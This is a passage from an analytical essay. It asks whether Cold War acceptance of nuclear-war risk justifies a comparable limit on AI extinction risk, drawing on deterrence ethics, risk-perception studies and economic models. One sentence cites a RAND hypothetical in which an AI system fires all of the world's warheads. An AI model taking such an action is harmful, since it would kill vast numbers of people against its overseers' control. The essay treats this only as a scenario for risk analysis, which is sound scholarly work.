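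Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a bomb. In the late 1950s they postponed a decision while allowing research officially meant for protection against nuclear attack, which kept the option of a weapon open. Public opinion then moved against a Swedish bomb, and military leaders began to worry that it would take money from aircraft, ships and troops. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

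Sweden had no formal ally, but its military planners quietly prepared to receive Western help. In 1960 the US government secretly adopted a policy of being ready to assist Sweden against Soviet aggression as part of a NATO or United Nations response. The United States also discouraged Sweden from building a bomb. Sweden therefore went without its own nuclear arsenal while getting some protection from that of the United States, though like other neutral countries it remained exposed to the risk of nuclear war.

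South Africa at first chose to build the bomb, and by the end of the 1980s its white minority government had secretly made six. None of its neighbours had nuclear weapons, but Cuban troops with Soviet backing had been fighting in nearby Angola since 1975, and apartheid had left South Africa isolated. No great power had promised to defend it.

South Africa built the bombs to obtain that protection. If Soviet-backed forces seriously threatened the country, the government planned first to tell Western powers privately about the weapons, then to test one openly if they still would not intervene. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use the site. For a time, the weapons program added to the country's isolation.

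In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa the next year and ordered its nuclear weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. He said that the threat had receded and that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Critics suspect that his government also did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. South Africa is good evidence that a state can give up nuclear weapons when it feels safer, but not that it can do so while it feels threatened.

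Sweden was close to a nuclear superpower and did not build the bomb, while South Africa built it without having a nuclear-armed neighbour, so an adversary's arsenal evidently does not determine the decision by itself. The hope of outside protection explains much of the difference, though domestic politics also mattered in both countries. The United States and the Soviet Union had no stronger protector to rely on, so Sweden's restraint is weak evidence about whether either of them could have disarmed alone. The hydrogen bomb debate concerned an easier question than disarming alone, because the United States would have kept its atomic bombs in any case.

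### The security dilemma as a payoff table

The hydrogen bomb is a clear example of the security dilemma. Each cell in the table below scores the outcome for the United States first and the Soviet Union second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, but they fit the Joint Chiefs' reasoning and assume that Stalin thought the same way.

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
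|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Soviets hold back, the United States scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the Soviets build, the United States scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the same is true for the Soviets. Both therefore build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

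In 1949, Oppenheimer's majority thought that even an American monopoly on hydrogen bombs would be worse than a world without them. If both governments had shared this view, the 3s and 4s in the table would change places, and each side's best choice would depend on how much it trusted the other to hold back. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back scores 4q + 1(1 − q) on average and building scores 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is more than one half.

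A country that can detect its rival's tests needs less trust in that rival to hold back. If York was right, a country that held back could detect its rival's test and catch up before the delay did much harm, so being second would be only slightly worse than building at the same time. Raising the score for being second from 1 to 1.8 makes holding back the better choice whenever q is more than one in six. The threshold depends on the invented scores, but a test ban with reliable detection would have made restraint less risky under any similar set of scores.

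In effect, Sakharov thought q was close to zero. Building then still scores higher than refusing, but only by 2 to 1.8. The majority of the General Advisory Committee would have ranked refusing above building even then, because they thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation and expected an American hydrogen bomb to do harm itself.

The table leaves out how each side's conduct changes the other's beliefs. American officials saw the Soviet atomic test as a challenge that required a response, and the Soviets treated that response as a reason to hurry. This could happen even if neither side was planning an attack. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov recalls that his main motive was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". Strauss or Teller could have written the same. Sweden might have faced a smaller version of this problem,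 since nuclear weapons meant to stop an invasion would have given Soviet planners a reason to destroy Swedish air bases at the start of a war.

### Existence, rationality and necessity

Truman reportedly reasoned that he had no choice but to build the bomb because the Soviets could build it too. This reasoning combines three claims: that a rival programme existed, that it made building the bomb rational, and that it made building the bomb unavoidable. People make similar claims about competition in AI. In both cases, evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

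In 1950, American officials guessed correctly that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb programme. The wartime scientists had also guessed about Germany's programme, but had greatly overestimated it. In both cases, Americans based their guesses mainly on the adversary's abilities and character. Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to discover, and a government that fears being second will tend to act on the more alarming guess.

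Truman's decision to build was probably rational, given what he knew of Stalin and the choices he had. Even Bundy, who regretted that nobody had explored a test ban, thought so. But York's comparison suggests that waiting would also have been reasonable. If so, the Soviet programme did not force Truman to build.

The evidence that building was unavoidable is much weaker. All eight scientific advisers at the October meeting and three of the five commissioners recommended against it, and they had considered that the Soviets might go ahead. The reaction at home would have been the hardest thing for Truman to avoid. That was a real constraint, but it came from American politicians and voters, or from what officials expected of them, and only indirectly from Moscow.

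These cases give some support to the benchmark argument's premise that people could have refused the risk. Governments had more freedom than they admitted, so their decisions are some evidence of the risks they were willing to run. But very few people had that freedom. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb before most Americans knew he was considering it, and South Africans learned about their country's bombs only after the government had dismantled them. Swedish voters, by contrast, debated building the bomb before their government decided against it.

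## Moral arguments about imposing nuclear risk

Most people lived with the risk of nuclear war, but that does not mean anyone was entitled to impose it. Some writers on technology have treated long-standing behaviour as a guide to how much danger a society finds acceptable. Philosophers and churches asked instead whether deterrence could justify the danger it created.

### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

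In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science*. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, he had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power. He used accident statistics to work out how safe a new technology should be. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so regulators could hold new ones to the same balance.

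Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, by how much people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as electric power, by how much it added to their income. For the same benefit, people tolerated about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The tolerated risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people tolerated about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

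Starr called an activity involuntary if a controlling body, such as a government, set the terms of people's exposure to it. Nuclear deterrence fits this definition, and Starr's standards for involuntary risks were strict. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on each person's chance of being killed. A 1% annual risk of a war that killed half the population would give each person a 1-in-200 annual chance of death, which is 50 times that limit. Under his cube rule, however, acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so a benefit less than four times as large would justify 50 times the risk. A government that makes its own estimate of the benefit of deterrence could therefore justify almost any level of risk.

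The method is also circular, which matters for the benchmark argument. If a risk's persistence proves that society has struck the right balance, then no lasting risk can be too high.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein replied that behaviour reflects ignorance, habit and a lack of options as well as preference. Their paper *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* gives the example of people who settle on flood plains because the soil is fertile. A farmer there may not know how often the river floods, or may have no other land, so his presence doesn't show that he finds the risk acceptable.

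In 1978 the three psychologists and two colleagues directly surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. One group rated the benefits of each and another rated the risks. Everyone then judged how much safer each activity would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. The instructions defined "acceptable" as good enough given the cost of further safety, rather than ideal. Participants also rated nine qualities of each risk, such as how voluntary, familiar and dreaded it was.

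If society had reached Starr's balance, riskier activities should have seemed more beneficial. The survey found little systematic relationship between risk and benefit, and participants thought most of the risks were too high. Starr's pattern fit the risks they would accept better than the existing ones. When the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants called acceptable, risk rose with benefit, and participants allowed more risk from voluntary activities.

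The respondents were a small group of politically active people from one town, and they gave up nothing by asking for more safety. But when other researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years later with a more varied group of Americans, the ranking of the risks had hardly changed. Nuclear war was not on the original list. The large majorities for a mutual nuclear freeze in the 1980s suggest that people would have counted it among the risks they lived with but considered too high.

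Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. That may go too far, since regulators set limits and people live by them. But people's tolerance of a risk is only weak evidence that it was acceptable, and weaker still when a government imposed the risk and kept much of the relevant information secret. Defending nuclear risk as acceptable requires an argument about what the risk achieved.

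### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Many critics of deterrence objected to the threat itself, whatever the chance of war. They argued that retaliation after an all-out attack would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. If it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, then a government that sincerely threatens retaliation is already doing wrong, even if the threat prevents war.

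Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called the middle step of this argument the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and argued that it fails in what he called special deterrent situations. A defender is in such a situation if four things are true:

1. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
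3. The harms on both sides are very large, and the retaliation would do no more harm than the offence, or roughly the same.
4. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka assumed that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, consequences override other moral considerations, as long as the best course carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He argued that forming the intention to retaliate meets this condition, because it will probably prevent a catastrophe and probably never lead to retaliation. He concluded that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

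Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention is unusual because it affects what the adversary does, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to carry it out. Kavka thought any moral judgment of the intention had to take these effects into account.

Kavka concluded that a rational and good person could not sincerely intend to commit mass murder, so in a special deterrent situation such a person might have to try to become worse. A nation that already had the intention might be wrong to reform itself. He presented these conclusions as paradoxes and didn't claim to have resolved them.

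The philosopher David Gauthier tried to resolve the corresponding paradox about rationality by arguing that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out. In his 1987 book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replied with an example. Somebody will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have the money you have no reason to drink. The reply is persuasive, and it implies that the people who maintain a deterrent should hope that nobody obeys the order to retaliate if deterrence fails.

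Strict absolutists reject Kavka's starting assumption. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, a review of a book that condemns deterrence, compares deterrence to taking organs from healthy people to save patients with kidney failure. The duty to care for the sick is real, but some ways of fulfilling it are forbidden even if no others exist. Kavka could answer that the surgeon actually kills someone, while a successful deterrent kills nobody. That answer works against absolutists who forbid only certain acts, but Kavka conceded that it fails against those who also forbid certain intentions.

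His argument may also prove less than it seems to, because a government might deter an attack without intending to retaliate. It could keep the weapons and leave the decision open, and an adversary would hardly dare to attack. Kavka took this possibility seriously but worried that such a policy would be less reliable. Deterrence has to work against reckless leaders as well as cautious ones, and the Western democracies were slow to recognise what kind of leader Hitler was. If a milder policy made war more likely, it could increase the danger even to the enemy civilians it was meant to spare.

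Several philosophers who opposed or doubted deterrence agreed with Kavka that the wrongful intention was not the decisive issue. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan rejected the objection based on intention but held that there were other strong moral arguments against the policy. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis largely accepted Kavka's analysis but noted that forming a deterrent intention might be wrong simply because it was too risky.

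That possibility limits what Kavka's defence can show about a 1% annual risk. He required that the threat would "very likely" work, so a low chance of failure is one of his premises. A policy with a 36% chance of ending in war over 45 years is more likely to succeed than to fail, but few people would call its success very likely. When critics demanded near certainty, he replied that the acceptable chance of failure also depends on how bad the offence would be. His defence of the threat therefore depends on comparing risks.

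### A small chance of war or a larger chance of defeat

Kavka saw a superpower's choice as one between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. The usual way to compare such options is to multiply each loss by its probability. Suppose deterrence ends in war with probability p, disarmament ends in domination with probability q, and war is W times as bad as domination. Deterrence is then the better bet if

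p × W < q

Since q can't be more than 1, there is a limit to how bad nuclear war can be before deterrence stops being worth the risk. The table uses q = 1, the value most favourable to deterrence, which means that disarmament would have made Soviet domination certain.

| Annual risk of war under deterrence | Risk over 45 years | Deterrence is the better bet only if war is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.3% | less than 75 times as bad as domination |
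| 0.1% | 4% | less than 23 times as bad |
| 0.5% | 20% | less than 5 times as bad |
| 1% | 36% | less than 3 times as bad |

Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and still defends deterrence on these grounds must think such a war would have been less than three times as bad as Soviet rule. Some Cold War Americans may have believed that. It is harder to believe if the war would have killed hundreds of millions of people, many in countries the Soviet Union was never likely to occupy.

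Kavka did not think anyone knew the probabilities or the losses well enough to calculate each policy's expected losses. He also rejected the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which would favour disarmament however unlikely war was. He proposed instead that people should choose the policy that makes disaster less likely when they can rank the chances of two disasters but can't measure them, and the disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude. He thought deterrence made disaster less likely and concluded that it was permissible.

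The principle is sensible when the disasters are comparable, as when a patient must choose between two operations that could each be fatal. That condition is doubtful here, because Soviet rule in eastern Europe ended after about 45 years, whereas a war that destroyed civilisation might be irreversible. Nobody in 1980 knew that Soviet rule would end, but people knew that other empires had ended.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey compared nuclear deterrence with unilateral disarmament by the number of people each policy would be expected to kill. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises his earlier argument that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would cause at least 15 times as many casualties as a one-sided attack on a United States that had disarmed alone. By this measure, deterrence is better only if it makes nuclear war more than 15 times less likely than an attack would be after disarmament,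 and Lackey did not believe it did.

Lackey's test is hard to pass over a long period. The chance of an attack on a disarmed America could not have exceeded 100%, so deterrence fails if its own risk over the whole period is more than 1 in 15, or about 0.15% a year for 45 years. At a risk of 1% a year, deterrence fails even if disarmament would have made a Soviet attack certain. But if the Cuban crisis accounted for nearly all the danger of the Cold War and Bundy's ceiling of 1 in 100 was right, deterrence passes as long as a disarmed America would have faced more than a 15% chance of attack. Whether deterrence saved lives on balance thus depends on the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy, which nobody has been able to settle.

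Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin both published criticisms of Lackey's original article. Counting lives gives no weight to political freedom or the danger of nuclear blackmail, although Lackey discussed blackmail and other consequences elsewhere. The factor of 15 depends on what sort of war one imagines. Besides unilateral disarmament, the alternatives to the arsenals of the 1980s included a mutual freeze and a smaller arsenal, which might have deterred the Soviet Union as well as a large one. So even if keeping the existing arsenals was better than unilateral disarmament, it could still have imposed far more risk than necessary.

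The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected to gambling on unknown probabilities. Deterrence is acceptable only if it is very unlikely to fail, and there is no record of failures from which to estimate how unlikely that is. In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, Goodin (1995) criticised the conventional wisdom that policymakers must learn to live with uncertainty. He accepted this where no certainty was available, but warned against "renouncing the quest for certainties even where they can reasonably be sought". He argued that disarmament could make some nuclear catastrophes impossible, while deterrence could only make them improbable.

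Attempts to calculate the risk from near misses show that Goodin was right about the evidence. But disarmament doesn't offer certainty either. If one side disarms, the other can still attack it. If both disarm, they still know how to build nuclear weapons and might race to rebuild them in a crisis.

A mathematical analysis by Nelson, published by a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, shows what follows. Nelson considers someone who regards a nuclear catastrophe as infinitely bad. That seems to make the case for disarmament overwhelming, but a catastrophe is infinitely bad under either policy, so the decision depends on which policy makes it less likely. Disarmament is preferable only if it is benign, in the sense that

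a > d + w × t

Here a is the yearly rate of nuclear catastrophes if states keep their weapons, d is the yearly rate after disarmament, t is the one-off chance of a catastrophe during disarmament, and w is the weight given to that transition.

For small risks, someone who plans for a given number of years should set w at about one divided by that number. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year with the weapons and 0.5% a year without them, and the process of disarming adds a one-time risk of 10%. Spread over ten years, that 10% brings the risk of disarming to 1.5% a year, so keeping the weapons is safer. Spread over a century, it brings the risk to only 0.6% a year, so disarming is safer. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about every probability can disagree about the policy because they plan over different periods.

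Goodin and Kavka both accepted that nobody could measure the chances, and both of their recommendations require a judgment about which of two chances is larger.

### The bishops' conditions

The US Catholic bishops approved their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* in May 1983, at the height of the freeze campaign. A passage reprinted in Crisis Magazine's *The Moral Case for the Strategic Defense Initiative* describes the dilemma as having two dimensions, the danger of nuclear war and "the independence and freedom of nations and entire peoples". The bishops condemned attacks on cities and any first use of nuclear weapons, and they were highly sceptical that a nuclear war could stay limited. But they gave deterrence what they called a strictly conditioned moral acceptance.

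The bishops attached three conditions to their acceptance of nuclear deterrence. The weapons could exist only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans to fight and win a nuclear war. The United States should seek enough weapons to deter, not superiority. And deterrence had to be a step towards progressive disarmament, so the government should judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops were following Pope John Paul II, who had said in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable in the conditions of the time if it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself.

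Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant who accepted deterrence, argued in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that the bishops' letter was inconsistent because it tolerated possessing nuclear weapons, at least for a while, but condemned virtually every use of them. He thought this position was unlikely to support the bishops' conclusion for long. It was flawed in logic, in his view, and also in practice, since a threat that nobody believes may not deter.

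Anthony Kenny, a philosopher and former priest, argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* that no desirable goal could rationally justify starting a nuclear war. If any morally permissible use is too small to frighten anyone, deterrence must rely on a threat to do wrong. The bishops could have replied that an adversary has to reckon with the weapons whatever moralists say about them. That is probably true, but it means that the bishops' acceptance of deterrence depended on Soviet leaders doubting that Americans would follow the bishops' teaching.

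The condition about disarmament proved hard to enforce because the bishops set no deadline for progress and no standard for how much was enough. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) reports that they later reaffirmed their judgment, again without a time limit and without demanding that the government transform the policy. Nearly three decades after the letter, the practice of deterrence was essentially unchanged. The United States had far fewer deployed weapons, but their destructive potential had not fallen in proportion.

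Those cuts were real progress, and a defender could say they at least partly met the condition. But a temporary permission can become permanent simply because nobody withdraws it. When Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, the Church's provisional judgment had stood for 35 years, most of them after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### People who never agreed

All these arguments weigh benefits against harms, but the benefits and harms did not fall on the same people. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the five countries he counted as practising deterrence had 33% of the world's population. The other two-thirds faced the danger without controlling any of the weapons. Many of them, such as people in India or Brazil, had no American promise of protection either.

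Gerald Dworkin's 1985 article *Nuclear Intentions* examined the moral status of threats that put civilians at risk. As Kavka describes his position, Dworkin held that anyone who makes such a threat must be able to justify it to the people it endangers by showing that they benefit overall. Kavka thought this was too strict. Societies quarantine infectious people to protect others, and they allow cars although some non-drivers lose more than they gain. A person in a room where dynamite is about to explode may throw it out of the window even though it might injure a passerby.

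These examples don't apply easily to deterrence. A quarantine law applies within a society whose members can change it, and it might protect any of them next time. The dynamite case is a single emergency, while governments renewed the nuclear danger in every annual budget. Lackey drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that it is fair to impose a risk on people who impose a similar risk in return. Non-nuclear states could not impose such a risk, and the nuclear states were working hard to prevent them from ever doing so.

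Lackey also responded to the comparison with driving. He supposed that a nuclear war caused a climatic disaster that killed 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year at the time, so they would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would have to prevent nuclear war for that long to be no deadlier to outsiders than driving was to Americans. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the expected toll abroad is 2 million people a year, or 100 times the toll from driving. Scientists still disagree about how severe the climatic effects would be, but at that level of risk, the two tolls would match only if a war killed a hundredth as many people abroad as Lackey supposed.

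Defenders of nuclear deterrence can argue that it also benefited neutral countries, because a third world war fought without nuclear weapons would have reached them too. Many of these countries may have benefited, but their governments never agreed to accept the nuclear risk in exchange, and most non-nuclear states have since voted for a treaty that rejects deterrence.

Children could not consent either, though parents often accept risks for them, as when they agree to surgery. This consent is legitimate because the parents know the risk and are acting for the child's benefit. Parents in 1970 did not know the risk, and many who tried to protect their children did so by opposing the weapons. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* describes an official who had to answer letters from the public about cruise missiles. He had little trouble with technical claims but found it difficult to answer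 people who wrote that the weapons were wicked and that they feared for their children's future.

Rendall (2021) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, with future people the largest group, and concludes that continued reliance on large arsenals is indefensible. He argues that this reliance persists because nuclear weapons make major war less likely, which benefits people alive now, while voters and politicians give little weight to distant losses. McMahan (1986) argues that no real policy offered a choice as stark as being "red" or dead, and that a fair comparison of the two would have to count people everywhere and in later centuries, who had no stake in the quarrel.

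Future people had agreed neither to the risk of nuclear war nor to the risk of Soviet rule. If imposing a risk without consent were always wrong, every policy open to Truman or Kennedy would have been wrong, including disarmament, so the lack of consent alone can't settle the matter. It still makes imposing nuclear risk harder to justify, because a government must show that its policy is defensible to people who gain little from it, and can't do so by pointing to a benefit that its own citizens chose.

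The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* suggests that the living owe later generations roughly equal chances of survival, though nobody can promise them a world without risk. By that standard, a dangerous decade might be excusable if it led to a safer century, but a constant 1% annual risk of nuclear war would not be, because each generation would leave the next with the same odds and a smaller chance of being born at all.

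### What the defenders claimed

Most serious defenders of deterrence held that the risk of nuclear war was justified because the alternative was worse, and that governments had a duty to reduce that risk. This claim is narrower than the one the benchmark argument depends on, because none of them argued that some annual probability of nuclear war was acceptable in itself. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, which Goodin quotes, called living with nuclear weapons "our only hope" but added that this required perseverance in making war less likely. Kavka opposed a less threatening form of deterrence partly because he thought disarmament was unlikely except over a relatively long period.

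Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had served in the American government, defended deterrence in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*, subject to conditions. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he still thought some risk was unavoidable, the moral task was to lower it, and abolition might be a worthy long-term goal. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) replied that his conditions could no longer be met in a more complex world, and called for a strategy to replace deterrence. Both sides assumed that deterrence had to meet such conditions to be justified.

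The claim that deterrence is provisional is the easiest part of the defence to abuse, since a government can always say that the time for disarmament has not yet come. Still, the defence depended on that claim, and on there being an adversary. Kavka's argument applies only when a threat is likely to be necessary to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. Without the prospect of such an offence, it does not justify imposing even a small risk of catastrophe on others.

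## Converting nuclear war odds into a limit for AI

Suppose the benchmark argument is sound, and people knowingly and freely tolerated a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. To hold AI to the same standard, a regulator would still have to convert that figure into a limit on the chance that AI causes human extinction, the outcome that most worries many researchers. This requires adjusting for time, severity, the alternative and the benefit.

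### A yearly risk and a single step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a state risk as one that comes from remaining in some condition and grows with the time spent there, and a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new condition. Nuclear war was a state risk. Governments could in principle have reduced it in any year, and each year without war gave them another chance to reconsider. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest step risk, and nobody could reconsider a step that ended in extinction.

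The one-off risk equivalent to 1% a year depends on how many years count as one decision. If governments decided afresh with each annual budget whether to keep running the nuclear risk, they never accepted more than 1% at a time. If they committed themselves to the whole Cold War, they accepted 36%, but nobody in 1950 knew how long it would last. A planner who meant to accept the risk for ten years and then reconsider accepted 9.6%. The chance to reconsider was valuable, and an irreversible step in AI would not offer it, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures. On the other hand, a year of nuclear risk provided only a year of deterrence, whereas a successful step in AI could bring lasting benefits.

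The risk from AI may also accumulate over time. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the risk of extinction builds up as AI speeds up economic growth. If companies released ten models in succession, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6%. The limit for each model would have to be much lower than the limit for all ten together.

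Anyone facing a dangerous step can also wait for it to become safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to go ahead is when the rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of background danger. Nuclear war is part of that background danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects at about 1 in 1,000 a century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If nuclear war were the only other danger, even a small yearly improvement in AI safety would therefore justify waiting.

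### War and extinction

A 1% chance of nuclear war implies a much smaller chance of human extinction. Scouras sees no credible way for nuclear war to end the species, and describes how earlier fears of extinction lost support. In the 1950s many people expected fallout to poison the whole planet, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Scientists came to see that fallout would be more limited, and concern moved to damage to the ozone layer. It then moved to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Few scientists seem to think even a nuclear winter would kill everyone.

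Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reached a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team judged that some people would most likely survive even if an AI system fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. But the world's arsenals were almost six times as large at their peak, so this finding doesn't directly cover the Cold War.

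The philosopher Toby Ord is less confident that humanity would recover. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one at 1 in 1,000, as cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* These estimates imply that about 1 in 50 full-scale wars would cause an existential catastrophe. The table applies this 1-in-50 figure and three other assumed values to a 1% annual risk of full-scale war, treating Ord's figure as if it referred to extinction alone.

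| Assumed chance that a full-scale war ends humanity | Chance of extinction per year | Chance over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 2% (from Ord's estimates) | 1 in 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2.7 million |

These figures may still be too high, since the few recent estimates for a very large war are nearer 0.1% a year than 1%.

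One objection would make this adjustment smaller. People's choices reflect what they believed at the time, and someone who had read *On the Beach* and thought a war would kill everyone believed they were living with a risk of extinction. Part of the public may have believed this, but the officials who made the decisions are less likely to have.

The other objection is that extinction would not kill many more people than the worst nuclear wars. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion of the fewer than 9 billion people alive. Extinction would then kill at most 1.8 times as many, so someone who counts only those deaths would lower a 1% limit to about 0.6% at the least. Their assumption depends on disputed research about nuclear winter, and Shulman expects a milder famine, though he puts the expected deaths in the billions. The much larger reductions in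 the table are for people who think extinction is worse mainly because it would prevent all future generations.

### The risk that the weapons added

A decision to keep a dangerous technology shows how much extra risk somebody would accept in order to have it. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the extra risk is

p(with the technology) − p(without it)

American and Soviet leaders held that disarming unilaterally would make war or conquest more likely. Suppose the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who put the annual risk of nuclear war at 1% in 1970, thought the risk of war or conquest would be 1.5% without the American arsenal. Keeping it would then have lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points in their view, so even someone unwilling to accept any extra risk would have kept it. If they thought the risk without the arsenal was 0.9%, they accepted an extra 0.1 points. Nobody seems to have recorded their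 estimate of the risk without the arsenal.

Officials still argue that nuclear weapons save lives. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included a graph in which war deaths, as a share of world population, are lower after 1945 than at any earlier time since 1600. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the graph from its stated source, and found that it combined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of unequal length. In their corrected version, the death rate since the Second World War is comparable to that of many earlier periods. Major wars have usually led to a lull, so the graph can't show that nuclear weapons caused this one.

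If the official claim is wrong, the weapons may have added a good deal of risk. But governments believed they were making their countries safer, so they would have imposed that risk by mistake. Their decisions would not show that they were willing to accept it.

The calculation is different for the world as a whole, because there could be no nuclear war if no country had nuclear weapons, although there might be more conventional wars. Similarly, a world that never builds dangerous AI can't be destroyed by it, so almost all of the risk from AI is extra, unless AI would also prevent other disasters.

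Bostrom argues that it would. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

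(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

These thresholds show when people would live longer on average, which is a poor guide to what they would agree to. Few patients would choose an operation with a 96% chance of killing them when they could expect another 40 years without it. The model also ignores future generations and the option of waiting. Bostrom's later models include that option, and in them a delay of several years is often best when the initial risk is high. His thresholds are based on comparing AI with ordinary mortality, not with Cold War risk, so anyone who uses them is no longer using the nuclear benchmark.

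### Preventing a loss and making a gain

Governments valued deterrence for what it prevented, and people take larger risks to avoid a disaster than to improve a tolerable life. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rational leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative was a 99% chance of losing a war. Without the threat of defeat, cures, convenience and wealth would have to justify the same 10% risk.

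A formula in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), gives an estimate of this difference. It uses a standard measure of risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times the average American's annual consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, a person would accept up to a 17% chance of death to prevent their consumption from halving permanently, but only 8% to double it. With a risk aversion of 3, the figures are 25% and 6%. A person would therefore accept two to four times as much risk to prevent the loss as to make the gain.

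Jones's own calculation compares a world that grows by 2% a year without AI with one that grows much faster but first faces a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

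People with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept only a small chance of extinction, even in exchange for unlimited wealth, because they already have most of the benefit that money can bring them. Growiec and Prettner also find very little tolerance of extinction risk when risk aversion is above 1, however fast the economy grows. The limit also depends on whose preferences count. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so more reason to gamble.

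Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. If AI halved the death rate, most people in Jones's model would accept a risk of more than one in four. This weakens the claim that AI offers only gains, since preventing deaths from disease also prevents a loss. However, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and those people would set lower limits.

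### How far the limit moves

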